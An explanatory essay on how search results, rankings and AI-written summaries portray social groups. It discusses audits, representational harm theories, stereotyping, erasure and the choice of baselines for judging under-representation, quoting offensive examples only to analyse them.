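# How Search Results, Rankings and Summaries Represent Social Groups, and How This Affects Beliefs

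## How search engines, rankings and summaries select what people see

Search engines, ranking systems and automated summaries show people a small selection from far more material than anyone could look through. When the material concerns groups of people, such as engineers, nurses, migrants or the inhabitants of a country, the selection also suggests who these people are and what they do. A group may be missing or appear only in certain roles. Researchers have asked how such selections come about and how they affect readers' beliefs and the group itself.

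A search system might have 1,000 pictures of engineers to select from, 200 of which show women. The full set is called the source pool. A reader searches for "engineer" and sees ten of the pictures. If the system chose the ten at random, two would show women on average, and about one selection in nine would include no women. Search systems instead narrow the pool in steps, and the share of pictures showing women can change at each step. The numbers that follow are only an illustration.

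Each stage of an image search, from collecting the pictures to summarising them, can change the share that shows a particular group. Suppose women make up 25% of the engineers in the reader's country but only 20% of those in the collected pictures, perhaps because many of the pictures come from old company brochures. When someone searches for "engineer", the system first retrieves, say, the 100 pictures whose captions best match the word. If the caption writers tended to call the men "engineer" and the women "member of the design team", only 12 of the 100 may show women. The system then ranks the 100. If it favours pictures that earlier users clicked on, and those users mostly clicked on men, perhaps one of the first ten shows a woman. A product that displays a single picture, or writes one sentence about what engineers look like, may leave women out altogether. The share has then fallen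 from 25% to 20%, 12%, 10% and finally zero, and nobody need have intended it. The share can also rise. For example, a designer who wants variety could add a rule that puts four women in the first ten.

Whether one woman in ten results is too few depends on the baseline, which is the distribution used for comparison. Women make up 20% of the source pool and 25% of the workforce, while equal shares would give a baseline of 50%. A group is under-represented when its share of what the system shows is smaller than its share in the stated baseline. A page with four women in ten results therefore over-represents women relative to the pool and the workforce, but under-represents them relative to equal shares.

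A page with nine men also fits a stereotype, a generalised belief that members of a group have certain traits or roles. Stereotypes can be accurate, exaggerated or false. In the reader's country, "most engineers are men" is accurate but "engineers are men" is not.

Researchers find out how a real system behaves by auditing it, which means studying its outputs systematically. They usually work from outside the system, sending in queries, coding the results (man, woman, unclear) and comparing the totals with a baseline. A random draw would produce an all-male page about one time in nine, so a single screenshot of such a page proves little, and a good audit needs many queries.

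### How an engine finds and orders results

Before anyone types a query, a search engine's crawlers, programs that follow links from page to page, copy the pages they find, and an index records which words occur in each one. When a query arrives, the engine scores each candidate document and ranks them by score. BM25, a widely used scoring formula, gives a document a higher score if it contains words from the query. Rare words count more than common ones, each repetition of a word adds less to the score, and the formula corrects for the document's length. BM25 does not represent what words mean, so a page about a woman who designs bridges scores nothing for the query "engineer" unless that word is on the page.

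Newer retrieval methods convert the query and each document into long lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and then fetch the documents nearest to the query. Such a method would probably find the bridge designer. But it learns what counts as similar from existing text, and if that text mostly associates "engineer" with men, the numbers may reproduce that pattern. Commercial engines also use other signals, such as links from other sites and the user's location, and do not publish their full methods.

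The initial ranking has to be fast because the engine may be choosing among millions of documents, and fast methods are rough. Many systems therefore add a reranker, a model that compares each document at the top of the initial list with the query more closely and then reorders them. This can improve the ranking a lot. In *All Eyes on the Ranker*, Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues (2026) tried the query "famous doctor" on a snapshot of English Wikipedia. One researcher judged which articles were relevant, and on a measure of ranking quality where 1 is perfect, BM25 scored 0.09 and a reranker scored 1.

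More relevant search results do not necessarily contain a different mix of groups. Samuel, Van Durme and Yang (2026), in *Does Reasoning Make Search More Fair?*, gave six rerankers the top 500 Wikipedia articles for each of a set of queries. They measured the relevance of the resulting top ten and how closely the attention going to different groups (by gender, geography, occupation and other attributes) matched a target mix, with 1 as a perfect match. Starting from one BM25 list, the best reranker raised relevance from 0.54 to 0.76, while the group measure went from 0.336 to 0.338. None of the six rerankers changed the group measure by a meaningful amount, whether or not they wrote out a chain of reasoning before scoring a document. This is perhaps to be expected, since their instructions did not mention groups or fairness.

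Results for individual queries can change more than the average does. For a query about sailing and types of sailboats, seven of BM25's first ten articles concerned the United States. After one of the rerankers reordered the list, only three clearly did, with a fourth shared between the US and Britain, and articles tied to Indonesia, Palau and Portugal had moved up. So a reranker can change the mix for a given query without pushing it in a consistent direction across queries. It is also possible that the group measure hardly responds to anything Samuel and colleagues varied, since it stayed between 0.33 and 0.35 even when relevance was close to perfect.

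A reranker can only reorder the items that retrieval returns. If the 100 candidate pictures include no women, no ordering will show one. Rezk and colleagues cite work by Jaenich and colleagues, which found that getting into the candidate set affected a document's visibility more than its rank did, and that reranking alone was unlikely to fully correct a biased retrieval stage. Rank still matters because of position bias, which is people's tendency to look at and click on higher results whatever their quality.

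### When the result is a written answer

Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, distinguishes two kinds of search in *User experiences of Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Search*. Traditional search returns a ranked list of links. The newer kind returns a direct answer in ordinary language, either from a chatbot such as ChatGPT or in a summary of selected sources, which usually appears above the list of links.

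A language model writes these answers. It is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue a given text, one word or piece of a word at a time. In outline, the system turns the user's question into one or more queries and retrieves pages for them, much as an ordinary search engine would. The model then receives the question along with passages from those pages and uses the passages to compose an answer, often with links to the sources.

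Even rewording a query affects the results. When Samuel and colleagues had a language model turn lists of keywords into natural phrases, the relevance of plain BM25 results more than doubled, from 0.247 to 0.540, although the group measure again barely changed. Users are also giving search engines more text to interpret. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said queries in AI Mode, the company's conversational search feature, are about three times as long as traditional ones, Kanchwala reports in *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*.

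A written answer can leave out a group, or its members' views, because retrieval didn't find the relevant page or because the model didn't use the passage. The model can also add material that the retrieved passages don't contain, because patterns from its training shape the wording. The answer may also draw on a smaller pool of pages than the links do. According to EconoTimes' *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users* (2026), Google now lets website owners keep their pages out of its AI search features, both as sources and as links. If the sites that opt out write about different groups than the remaining sites do, the groups covered in the answers will differ too.

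Selection matters more when the reader gets one answer, partly because a single answer has less room to reflect the proportions of opinion. Suppose the pool holds 1,000 opinions on a new road, and 200 of them are objections, mostly from one neighbourhood. A list of ten with two objections keeps the proportion. A single sentence saying that residents welcome the road describes the majority correctly but leaves out the neighbourhood's objections. Readers of the list can also see that there are several sources and scroll on for more, while readers of the sentence get no sign that anyone disagreed. However, a written answer can state outright that about one engineer in five is a woman, which ten pictures cannot do. A summary therefore need not represent people less accurately, but its accuracy depends heavily on a few words.

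Readers could make up for this by opening the sources, and some do. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), a six-country survey from a research centre at the University of Oxford, a third of respondents said they consistently clicked through from AI-generated search answers, and 28% said they rarely or never did. Half of those who came across such answers trusted them. Records of behaviour suggest less clicking. In an analysis of 68,879 Google searches from March 2025 by Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, as summarised by EconoTimes, users clicked a conventional result on 8% of visits to pages with an AI summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. The summaries may not have caused this difference, since they may appear mostly on questions with short answers, where people would have clicked less anyway.

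In the Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* (2026), the researcher Amy Ross Arguedas explained that 4% of all respondents in 27 markets often or always click through from chatbots to news sources. This figure is low largely because few people use chatbots for news, and it does not cover the summaries on search pages.

Trust may also make readers less watchful. Rezk and colleagues ran workshops in which 21 people examined search results, including a ranking that the researchers had deliberately manipulated. When participants came to see the system as competent, they scrutinised it less and missed manipulations. The group was small and made up of volunteers from a university campus, but they had come to look for problems, which most search engine users do not do.

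### How many people read AI-written answers

Google reports the largest user numbers. Its AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of a results page, had more than 2.5 billion monthly users in May 2026, and AI Mode had more than 1 billion (Pichai, *I/O 2026*, 2026). Google has not disclosed how far the two audiences overlap, so adding the figures could count some people twice. In July, Google said it had combined the two features into a single search experience (Pichai, *Q2 2026 earnings call*, 2026). By comparison, OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users in September, though not all of them use it to look things up.

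A company's count of people who use its search summaries doesn't show how many read them, because the summaries appear whether or not anyone wants them. Ofcom's *From apps to AI search* (2025) notes that most people in the UK who see them were not looking for them. About 30% of UK searches showed a summary, and 53% of adults said they saw them often.

The best evidence on whether people read AI search summaries is a survey of 5,119 US adults from February 2026. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 60% said they read the summaries, 30% said they did not, and 10% were unsure. About four in ten used chatbots to search for information. The share who said they read the summaries ranged from 72% of adults under 30 to 38% of those aged 65 and over (Pew Research Center, *A majority of Americans overall say they read AI search summaries*, 2026). These figures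 are self-reported, and the 10% who were unsure suggest that some readers do not notice whether a summary is AI-written. The figures also do not show how often the summaries or chatbot answers concern social groups.

### Skewed output, changed belief, harm

A skewed output doesn't necessarily change what people believe, and a changed belief doesn't necessarily cause harm. The page in the earlier example shows one woman among ten engineers in a country where women hold a quarter of engineering jobs, so it is skewed relative to the workforce. But a reader who has worked in engineering for twenty years may take a picture from it for a slide without changing her beliefs.

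Another reader thought that about 2% of engineers were women, and after seeing the page he guesses 10%. Although the page under-represents women, it has moved his belief closer to the truth, so it would be odd to call that change a harm.

Search results may also cause harm without changing anyone's beliefs. A girl may find nobody like herself in the image results for a profession, but she may already have known how few women work in it. Some scholars hold that the results still harm her because of how they portray her group or leave it out, while others count this as harm only if it has some further consequence.

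The three also need different evidence. An audit can show that an output departs from a baseline. To learn whether beliefs change, researchers have to show different selections to different people and then ask them questions. Calling the result a harm also requires an argument for how it leaves people worse off or wrongs them.

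## What makes the representation of a group harmful

Early research on biased computer systems mostly concerned decisions, such as who gets a job, a loan or bail. Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach thought this focus was too narrow. Their 2017 conference paper, *The Problem With Bias*, distinguishes two kinds of harm. A system does allocative harm when it withholds a resource or an opportunity from members of a group. It does representational harm through the way it portrays a group or leaves it out. In a 2018 Microsoft Research podcast, Crawford gave an example of representational harm that does not directly deny anyone a job. An image search for "CEO" returned many white men in suits, and the first woman was quite often a Barbie doll.

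The same year, Crawford presented the distinction to a much larger audience in a lecture called "The Trouble with Bias", at a machine-learning conference in California. Wired's *Artificial Intelligence Seeks an Ethical Conscience* reports that the conference drew nearly 8,000 researchers. Gizmodo's *AI Professor Details Real-World Dangers of Algorithm Bias* quotes her as saying that representational harm arises "when systems reinforce the subordination of some groups along the lines of identity", whether or not anyone goes without a resource.

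An allocative decision, such as whether to approve a loan, happens at a particular moment, and researchers can count who was approved. Representation affects attitudes slowly and is harder to track, as Packt Hub's write-up of Crawford's lecture explains. Harmful representation can also lead to allocative harm. Crawford cited a 2013 report by Latanya Sweeney, who found that Google searches for names common among Black Americans brought up ads for criminal background checks. An employer who saw such an ad while looking up an applicant might turn the applicant down.

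Crawford went further and traced all allocative harm to representational harm. This seems too strong, since a fault in address data could make a lender's software reject everyone from one district without portraying anyone. Representational harm can also occur without allocative harm. *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms* (Chien and Danks, 2024) describes a borrower who gets a loan even though the software has classed them as a credit risk. Being classed that way may make the borrower think less of themselves. Researchers still use the distinction. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), for example, treats the two harms under separate headings.

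### Noble's search for "black girls"

Search results became a leading example of representational harm largely because of one query, "black girls". In *Algorithms of Oppression*, Noble (2018) describes typing it into Google in the spring of 2011 (elsewhere in the book, the fall of 2010) to find something that would interest her preteen stepdaughter and the girl's visiting cousins. She checked the results before showing them the screen and found a page filled with pornography. She had seen similar results in 2009, when a friend suggested the search, but had supposed that reading Black feminist texts on that laptop would change them. The results page she reproduces dates from 18 September 2011. By August 2012 Google had changed its algorithm, and pornography no longer headed the list.

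The query contained nothing sexual, and a Black girl might well type it to find out about people like herself. Google put these pages at the top of a list that, as Noble points out, many people take to be factual and neutral. This can harm her even if it doesn't deny her a job or a loan. Noble also argues that a minority has little influence over how a search engine represents it if clicks and advertising money help to decide the order. Misrepresentation harms marginalised groups more because people tend to judge their members by the group's reputation, while judging members of powerful groups as individuals.

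Later writers sometimes present Noble's example as a contrast between groups. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (Katzman, Wang and colleagues, 2023) cites her for pornographic results on "Black girls" but not on "white girls". But Noble wrote in Time that her 2013 searches for Asian, Latina and white girls, among others, also returned results that sexualised girls, commercialised them or made them curiosities. The contrast may therefore have been less clear than the citation suggests, at least by 2013. Noble's example is good evidence of what Google returned for an ordinary query on more than one occasion, but it doesn't show how common such pages were or how they affected the people who saw them.

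### Stereotyping, demeaning and erasure

Most accounts divide representational harm into at least three types. Suppose a reader asks a search engine about the economy of a region where migrants do most of the fruit picking and own a third of the shops. A summary that mentions migrants only as fruit pickers stereotypes them, because it reduces the whole group to one role. If it calls them a burden on the region, it demeans them by presenting them as less worthy of respect than other people. If it says that local farming families bring in the harvest, it erases them, because it fails to acknowledge that they are there.

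Under-representation differs from erasure in that the group still appears, but in too small a share of the results. If ten pictures of the region's shopkeepers include one migrant, they under-represent migrants but don't erase them. These types of harm can also overlap. Noble's results page demeaned Black girls, stereotyped them as sexual, and showed hardly anything about their ordinary lives, such as their hobbies and schoolwork.

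Katzman and colleagues drew finer distinctions for image tagging. Tagging software attaches words to pictures, and search engines use those words to find pictures, so a wrong tag can produce a wrong search result. The software can stereotype in two ways. It may infer a person's group from the activity, as when it tags a woman on a snowboard as a man. It may also infer the activity from the person's looks, as when it tags female doctors as nurses.

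Tags can stereotype people even when every tag is correct. Some systems tend to describe men by their professions and women by their appearance. Katzman and colleagues consider this pattern harmful because it suggests that men matter for their work and women for their looks.

Demeaning tags include racial slurs and also ordinarily harmless words applied to the wrong picture. Google Photos once tagged a picture of Black people as "gorillas". The word and the picture would have been harmless separately, but together they repeated an old way of treating Black people as less than human. Tagging a religious group's wedding clothes as "costume" is a milder example.

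Erasure can happen when software fails to recognize members of a group, such as when it doesn't tag people in hijabs as people. It can also happen when the software detects the people but leaves out important context. For example, it might tag a picture of suffragists on a march with "people", "walking" and "street", which omits the reason for the march.

Katzman and colleagues add a fourth type, reifying, which means treating a social group as natural and fixed when its boundaries are contested. Software that sorts every face into "man" or "woman" does this. It also denies people the chance to say who they are, which Katzman and colleagues class separately, as a harm to individuals.

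Distinguishing the types is useful because a remedy for one can cause another. A developer who deletes all the tags for social groups stops the software from reifying them, but a search for one of those groups may then find nothing, which is a kind of erasure. Forcing the software to use the same mix of tags for Black and white football players would remove a stereotyped difference, but perhaps also any sign that race had affected the players' lives. Katzman and colleagues think the right choice depends on the use. A social media company might drop risky tags, while developers of software that describes pictures to blind users might decide that leaving a group out is worse than an occasional wrong tag.

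### Whether a portrayal can do harm by itself

Definitions of the types leave open why any of this counts as harm. On one view, the harm lies in what the portrayal does to people's beliefs, attitudes and conduct. The argument can be set out in three steps:

1. To harm people is to leave them worse off than they would otherwise have been.
2. A page of results can leave members of a group worse off only by changing what somebody believes, feels or does.
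3. So a page that changes none of these things harms nobody, however skewed it is.

On the other view, a group can have a complaint about the portrayal itself:

1. It is possible to wrong people without leaving them worse off. An insult that its target never hears and no listener believes is an example.
2. One way to wrong people is to present them publicly as inferior, or as if they did not exist.
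3. Some results pages and summaries do this.
4. So they wrong the group even if nobody who sees them changes their mind.

Many researchers draw on both views without choosing between them. Katzman and colleagues first describe representational harm by its effects on beliefs and attitudes, and therefore on a group's standing in society. But they object to erasure because it implies that the group's members are not worthy of recognition, and a tag could imply this even if nobody read it. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) stay closer to the first view in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, defining the harm by how outputs shape people's understanding of a group and lower its standing.

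Part of the disagreement is about words. Someone could accept both arguments and say that a demeaning page that has no effects wrongs a group without harming it. The question would then be whether the term "representational harm" should cover such wrongs. Noble's example doesn't settle this, because her shock and the distress she spared the girls are effects that can count as harm under the first view.

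A more substantial disagreement, about the third step of the second argument, is whether a results page can present anyone as inferior if nobody intended it to. An insult normally has a speaker who means it, whereas a ranking is computed from word counts, clicks and links. The "gorillas" tag suggests that intent is not necessary. As far as anyone knows, no engineer intended it, but the history of the comparison gives the tag its meaning. A page showing nine men among ten engineers has no settled meaning. It could express contempt for women's abilities or just reflect who has been photographed.

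### Harm as a change in the mind

Chien and Danks define representational harm as changes in how people think and feel about a group, including their own, where those changes could lead to physical, psychological, social or other harm to an individual. They collected papers that use the term and found that most define it by observable behaviour, such as discrimination, derogatory language or violence. Chien and Danks regard such behaviour as evidence of the harm rather than the harm itself.

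Critics have three main complaints about the behavioural definitions. The definitions don't account for readers who may think critically about a page instead of absorbing it. They also leave unclear whether a skewed output causes inequality or only reflects it. And they treat a negative association as bad in itself, although it may be accurate and useful. For instance, software that links low education to poor credit could help a government decide who needs financial support.

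The label "behavioural" fits some of these papers less well. Katzman and colleagues, for example, describe what tagging software does and how this affects a group's standing, but say little about how people then act. They also hold that representational harm affects a group as a whole, not specific individuals. Chien and Danks allow for harm at both levels and note that either can occur without the other. A page might make each of a million women very slightly less likely to apply for a job, which hardly matters to any one of them but could matter a great deal in total. It might also deter one woman completely without visibly affecting the group.

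In Chien and Danks's main example, a user asked ChatGPT for some famous soccer stars, and it named Lionel Messi, Cristiano Ronaldo, Neymar and others, all of them men. The answer was informative and didn't withhold any resource. But a girl who plays might conclude that women have little chance of recognition and stop thinking of soccer as a career. Another user might come to see soccer as a men's sport, and a third might not care. They present these as possible harms to check for and don't report that any occurred.

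This definition covers too much. Suppose the girl instead reads an accurate article on how few women earn a living from soccer, and she gives up the idea. Her beliefs have changed in a way that may leave her worse off, so by this definition the accurate article has done her a representational harm. Chien and Danks accept such results. They say that a more varied set of pictures of computer scientists could make men a little less likely to imagine themselves in the job, and they count this as a harm to men, but one that may be justified because men had no claim to the advantage. Their position is consistent, but to know which harms to object to, we need to know what portrayal each group is entitled to, and the definition doesn't specify that.

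### Harm as the effect of a speech act

In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) try to separate what a system does from what happens as a result. They start from the philosopher J. L. Austin's idea that people do things by speaking. For example, someone who says the words "Can you pass the salt?" is making a request, which Austin called the illocutionary act. If another person then passes the salt, that is a perlocutionary effect, a consequence of what was said.

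Corvi and colleagues, who include Wallach, treat the output of a language model in the same way. Stereotyping, demeaning and erasing are acts that the output performs, and the harm is their effect. They define each act by how it handles similarity and difference:

- A stereotyping output treats the members of a group as alike and as different from other people, and makes some trait a mark of the genuine member. "Gay men are not very masculine" is their example.
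- A demeaning output sets a group apart in a way that lowers it, without making the trait a test of membership, as in "Obviously bisexuals are messed up".
- An erasing output ignores differences that matter socially, so that society looks simpler than it is. Denying that bisexuality exists is one way to do this, and treating two distinct groups as the same is another.

The scheme also covers statements about what a group should do. Noble describes a 2013 United Nations campaign that used Google's suggested completions, including "stay at home" for "women should". Corvi and colleagues would class that completion as stereotyping, since it prescribes a role for the whole group.

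These acts do representational harm when they entrench a harmful social hierarchy, an arrangement that gives some groups more power, status or resources than others. Entrenchment here means "the further cementing in the world" of that hierarchy. On this account, it happens as soon as the system generates the output, because reproducing a picture of the world that contains the hierarchy already reinforces it. Changes in beliefs and feelings may come at the same moment or later. On this view, Chien and Danks are therefore describing some of the acts' effects rather than offering a real alternative.

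It is hard to see how a sentence could entrench a social hierarchy at the moment a model generates it. Suppose a model writes a demeaning sentence about a group, and a filter deletes it before anyone sees it. The hierarchy should now be slightly more entrenched, but it is difficult to say what has changed. If the only change is that the sentence came into existence, then the effect is the same as the act, and the framework was meant to separate the two. If the answer is that readers would have absorbed the sentence, then the harm depends on readers after all. Corvi and colleagues could reply that the sentence adds to a stock of similar sentences that together sustain the hierarchy, but this applies only to sentences that a person or a later system goes on to use.

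The framework also deals with single pieces of text. Corvi and colleagues acknowledge that it would need adapting for harms that lie in a distribution rather than in a single item. Many harms in search are of this kind. For example, image results for "engineer" can suggest that engineers are men if nearly all of them show men, even though no single picture would suggest this.

### Four test cases

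In a country where nine in ten nurses are women, an image search for "nurse" that shows nine women and one man is lopsided but accurate. For Chien and Danks, whether the page is harmful depends on the viewer. It may harm a boy who drops the idea of nursing after seeing it, but it does not harm a viewer who already knew the proportions. Kim and colleagues, however, argue that stereotyping can do harm even when the trait is accurate, because repeating the link between a group and a role reinforces the existing order. Their argument is more convincing for the summary "nurses are women" than for "about nine in ten nurses are women". The second summary accounts for the men, and it would be strange to call a correct statistic harmful simply because someone might dislike it.

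Some definitions of harmful representation cover falsehoods that flatter a group. Suppose a summary describes the children of one immigrant group as gifted at mathematics, when their results are average. A definition limited to unfavourable portrayals would exclude this. Chien and Danks count it as harmful if it affects people, and they cite research that links such "model minority" stereotypes to stress and low self-esteem. Corvi and colleagues include positive generalisations in stereotyping, and they class some praise as demeaning, for example when it reduces a group to its bravery in the face of adversity. Still, some of the children may also gain from a teacher's high expectations. The summary is inaccurate either way, but whether it leaves the children worse off overall depends on how it affects their lives.

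Whether an omission that nobody notices counts as harmful depends on what we compare it with. For example, a summary of a town's history might leave out the Roma families who lived there for two centuries, and its readers might never have heard of them. The readers' beliefs about the families are the same before and after reading, so on that comparison Chien and Danks's definition seems to find no harm. But compared with people who read a fuller summary, these readers have missed something they would have learned. The second comparison is better, because under the first, the most complete erasures, which leave nobody aware of the group, would be the least harmful. On the view that a portrayal can itself wrong a group, the families have a complaint regardless of the effect on readers. But every summary leaves out nearly everyone, so that complaint needs a reason why these families belonged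 in it. Their two centuries in the town are a good reason, though a single summer probably wouldn't be enough.

Suppose that nobody who sees the page with one woman among ten engineers changes their mind, just as the engineer of twenty years' standing didn't. If they also feel nothing, the page does no harm on Chien and Danks's account. It might still do harm on Corvi and colleagues' account, which doesn't require a reader to change, if their framework can be extended to a page of pictures. Neither account gives the right answer for every page. It seems wrong to say that Noble's results would have been acceptable if nobody had reacted to them. Noble writes that she must have met such results before and had "learned, or been trained, to somehow become inured to it", so a viewer who doesn't react may have been affected by earlier pages. For demeaning results, then, the portrayal is reason enough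 to object. The engineers page insults nobody, so its critics need either evidence that such pages affect people or an argument that women were owed a larger share of the pictures.

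## Choosing the baseline: under-represented compared with what?

Anyone who argues that women should make up a larger share of image search results has to say how large that share should be. In July 2013, women were 11% of the people in Google's top 100 image results for "CEO". *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (Kay, Matuszek and Munson, 2015) compared the results for this and 44 other occupations with US labour statistics. The University of Washington reported that, by those statistics, women were 27% of US chief executives in 2012.

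As with the engineers in the earlier example, how under-represented women appear depends on the baseline. Women made up 11% of the people pictured and 27% of the workforce, a shortfall of 16 percentage points. The ratio of the two shares is 11 ÷ 27, or about 0.41, so the results showed roughly four women for every ten expected from the workforce figures. *Laissez-Faire Harms* (2024), a study of the characters that language models write about, calls this the representation ratio. A ratio of 1 means the shares match exactly. Compared with equal shares of women and men, the same pictures are 39 points short and the ratio is 0.22.

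People also compare results with the source pool, with the users searching, or with a future they would like to see. The last two rows of the table use assumed figures.

| Baseline | Women's share | Shortfall of the 11% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| US chief executives, 2012 | 27% | 16 points | 0.41 |
| Equal shares | 50% | 39 points | 0.22 |
| Source pool | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| People searching, if half are women | 50% | 39 points | 0.22 |
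| Desired future, if the goal is 40% | 40% | 29 points | 0.28 |

### The present workforce

Someone who looks at 100 pictures of chief executives may take them as evidence of who runs companies, and pictures that match the workforce won't mislead them about that. Using the workforce as the baseline also separates accurate lopsidedness from stereotype exaggeration, where results are more lopsided than the baseline in the direction of the stereotype. Men held 73% of the chief executive jobs but were 89% of the people in the pictures, so the results exaggerated a real difference. Kay and colleagues treated the labour statistics as their "gold standard". They expected that matching Google's results to these statistics would require only small changes and would hardly affect how good people thought the results were.

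The main objection to using the workforce as the baseline is that its makeup partly reflects past discrimination. If women are 27% of chief executives because boards passed over qualified women for decades, search results that match the 27% make that share look natural.

The right workforce to compare with is also unclear. An article on gender stereotypes from SPSP, a society of social psychologists, puts women's share of chief executives at the 500 largest US corporations at 8%. By that baseline the ratio is about 1.4, and women were over-represented in the image results. The 8% dates from some years after the search, so the share in 2013 was probably lower. This baseline is defensible because pictures on the web probably favour the heads of famous companies over those of small ones.

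A similar choice is whether to compare pictures of an occupation with the people who work in it or with the whole population. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) compares generated pictures with US census data and rates the pictures of software developers as relatively accurate, because they show few Black and Hispanic people and the technology industry employs few. The same pictures would presumably have been rated much less accurate if they had been compared with the national population.

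Official statistics can leave people out too. The labour figures recorded only men and women, and Kay and colleagues labelled the pictures the same way to match, so both the figures and the labels left out people who are neither. *Laissez-Faire Harms* took its baseline for Middle Eastern and North African people from Wikipedia, because the census figures it used for other groups did not count them separately.

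### Equal shares

A baseline of equal shares requires no labour statistics and doesn't carry past discrimination forward. It also gives a girl and a boy who look up a profession the same number of examples of their own gender. Some queries have no population to compare with. For example, search engines often illustrate artificial intelligence with humanlike figures, but AI has no actual gender ratio. In their study of these image results, *Detecting race and gender bias in visual representation of AI*, Makhortykh and colleagues (2021) therefore counted it as a sign of bias if an engine made pictures with some features, such as male figures, easier to find than others.

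However, equal shares can mislead readers about the present. If half the pictures of chief executives showed women, a reader might conclude that women had reached parity and see no reason to ask what holds them back. An equal-shares standard also counts accurate results as skewed. Women were 86% of the people in the results for "nurse practitioner", within five points of their share of the job, but equal shares would require 50%.

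With an equal-share baseline, the result also depends on how many groups we count. Two genders get 50% each, and five ethnic groups get 20% each. If someone splits one of those five groups in two, every group's share falls to about 17%, although the people haven't changed.

Kay and colleagues thought that users might at first find balanced results worse, though perhaps not by much if the added pictures were as professional as the others. Professionalism matters because many of the top pictures of female construction workers showed models posing in skimpy costumes, so an engine that simply promoted pictures of women could reach 50% women while demeaning them.

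### The source pool

Comparing results with the source pool shows what the search engine itself contributed. *Text-to-Image Representativity Fairness Evaluation Framework* (2024) traces this standard to Mowshowitz and Kawaguchi, who wrote in 2002 that a fair search neither exaggerates nor marginalises any set of items in the database. If women were 11% of the people in all web pictures of chief executives, Google matched the pool exactly, but if they were 25%, retrieval and ranking cut their share by more than half. Kay and colleagues did not try to find out which figure was closer to the truth.

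This baseline is flawed because the pool is itself a selection. Kay and colleagues point out that if a search engine indexes biased material representatively, its results will have the same bias. Calling those results fair would excuse the engine but wouldn't help people who rely on them. Outsiders also can't see the whole pool, and it has no clear boundary. It might contain every picture of a chief executive or only those with "CEO" in the caption, and women's share could differ between the two.

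### The people who are searching

A search engine serves its users, who may reasonably hope to find people like themselves in the results. Google has made a similar argument about its image generator. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), then a senior vice president at the company, wrote that its users "come from all over the world" and that someone who asks for pictures of football players may want to see a range of people.

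For gender, the user baseline usually gives about the same answer as equal shares, but for ethnicity it may not. In a country where nine in ten users belong to one ethnic group and the rest to another, the smaller group would get half of the pictures under equal shares but a tenth under the user baseline.

The best objection is that facts don't depend on who asks. A query about Japan's prime ministers should bring up the same people in Nairobi as in Osaka. Serving users could also mean giving them what they prefer. Kay and colleagues found that people gave higher ratings to results that fitted the stereotype of the job, so an engine that followed those ratings might show even fewer women as chief executives.

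### A future that someone wants

Kay and colleagues mention another possible target, "idealized distributions of careers". Someone who thinks women should be 40% of chief executives might want search results to show that share now. The argument is that pictures influence what people aspire to, so results that match the current workforce help to keep it as it is. The photo agency Getty Images and Sheryl Sandberg's Lean In foundation reasoned similarly when they set out to improve stock pictures of working women. *Laissez-Faire Harms* treats census shares as a lower standard, since over-representing under-served groups means exceeding those shares.

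But people disagree about the future they want. According to the SPSP article, whether equal representation in all roles is attainable depends on why men and women still hold such different roles. A company that picked one future for all its users would be taking a side in that disagreement, probably without telling them. *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) describes an image generator that lets users choose equal shares, the proportions of a region or their own mix. Someone who requests "demographically neutral" pictures gets equal shares unless they change the setting. The designers had to choose some default, and a different one would have been no less neutral.

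The right baseline depends on the complaint. If the worry is that readers will get a false idea of who runs companies, the results should be compared with the workforce. If the question is whether Google's software made matters worse, they should be compared with the pool of images it drew from. A claim that women deserve a larger share of the pictures than they have of the jobs needs another baseline and a moral argument, which can't be derived from labour statistics. A critic who confuses these baselines might measure the 39-point gap from equal shares and accuse Google of distorting reality by that much. The gap from the workforce was 16 points, and some or all of it may have come from the pool.

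### Faithful to the news or to the world

A summary can match its sources and still misrepresent the world. The Shorenstein Center's *Are Women Being Left Out of AI?* (2026) draws on more than 78,000 US news articles about AI. In these articles, journalists cited men as experts 4.3 times as often as women and named men in headlines 14.6 times as often. Women therefore received about 19% of the expert citations and 6% of the headline mentions. *Four biases that leave under-represented groups out of GenAI-assisted journalism* similarly reports that women appear as experts, contributors or protagonists about a quarter as often as men.

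Suppose someone asks for a summary of what experts think about AI, and the system draws on these articles. If the summary names ten experts in the same proportions as the articles, about two will be women. That matches the sources, but we can't judge whether it matches the field without knowing how many AI experts are women, which the articles don't show. The Shorenstein Center also reports that women are under-represented in AI's technical and leadership roles, so the ratio probably reflects both the makeup of the field and journalists' choices about whom to call.

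Health reporting in Australia is a clearer case. Women make up 75% of the country's health workforce, yet a study of news articles from 2018 to 2022 found that men were over-represented as sources (Hochstrasser, 2026, *The media still quote men more often than women*). The baseline is still debatable, because journalists may mostly want senior doctors and professors, and women may hold fewer than 75% of those posts.

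A system could depart from the ratio in its sources without writing anything false. It could name five women and five men quoted in the articles and accurately report their views. It would be wrong only if it also said that the press quotes women and men equally. A summary that keeps the 4.3 ratio can also mislead, for instance by calling its eight men and two women "the leading experts on AI", since being quoted in the news doesn't show that someone leads the field. It could accurately call them "experts quoted in the US press".

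### Whether stereotypes are accurate

People sometimes defend lopsided search results by saying that the stereotype is true. Social psychologists disagree about how often stereotypes are accurate. The best-known defender of their accuracy is Lee Jussim, who cites more than 50 studies in *Stereotype Accuracy is One of the Largest and Most Replicable Effects*. In a typical design, a class of 30 students estimates the college graduation rates of five demographic groups, and the researcher correlates the class's average estimates with census figures. Nearly all correlations based on averaged estimates exceed 0.5, as do about half of those based on one person's estimates. Fewer than 5% of all effects in social psychology are that large. The data from Kay and colleagues also fit this pattern. Before participants saw any search results, the actual percentages of women in various jobs accounted for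 about 72% of the variation in participants' guesses.

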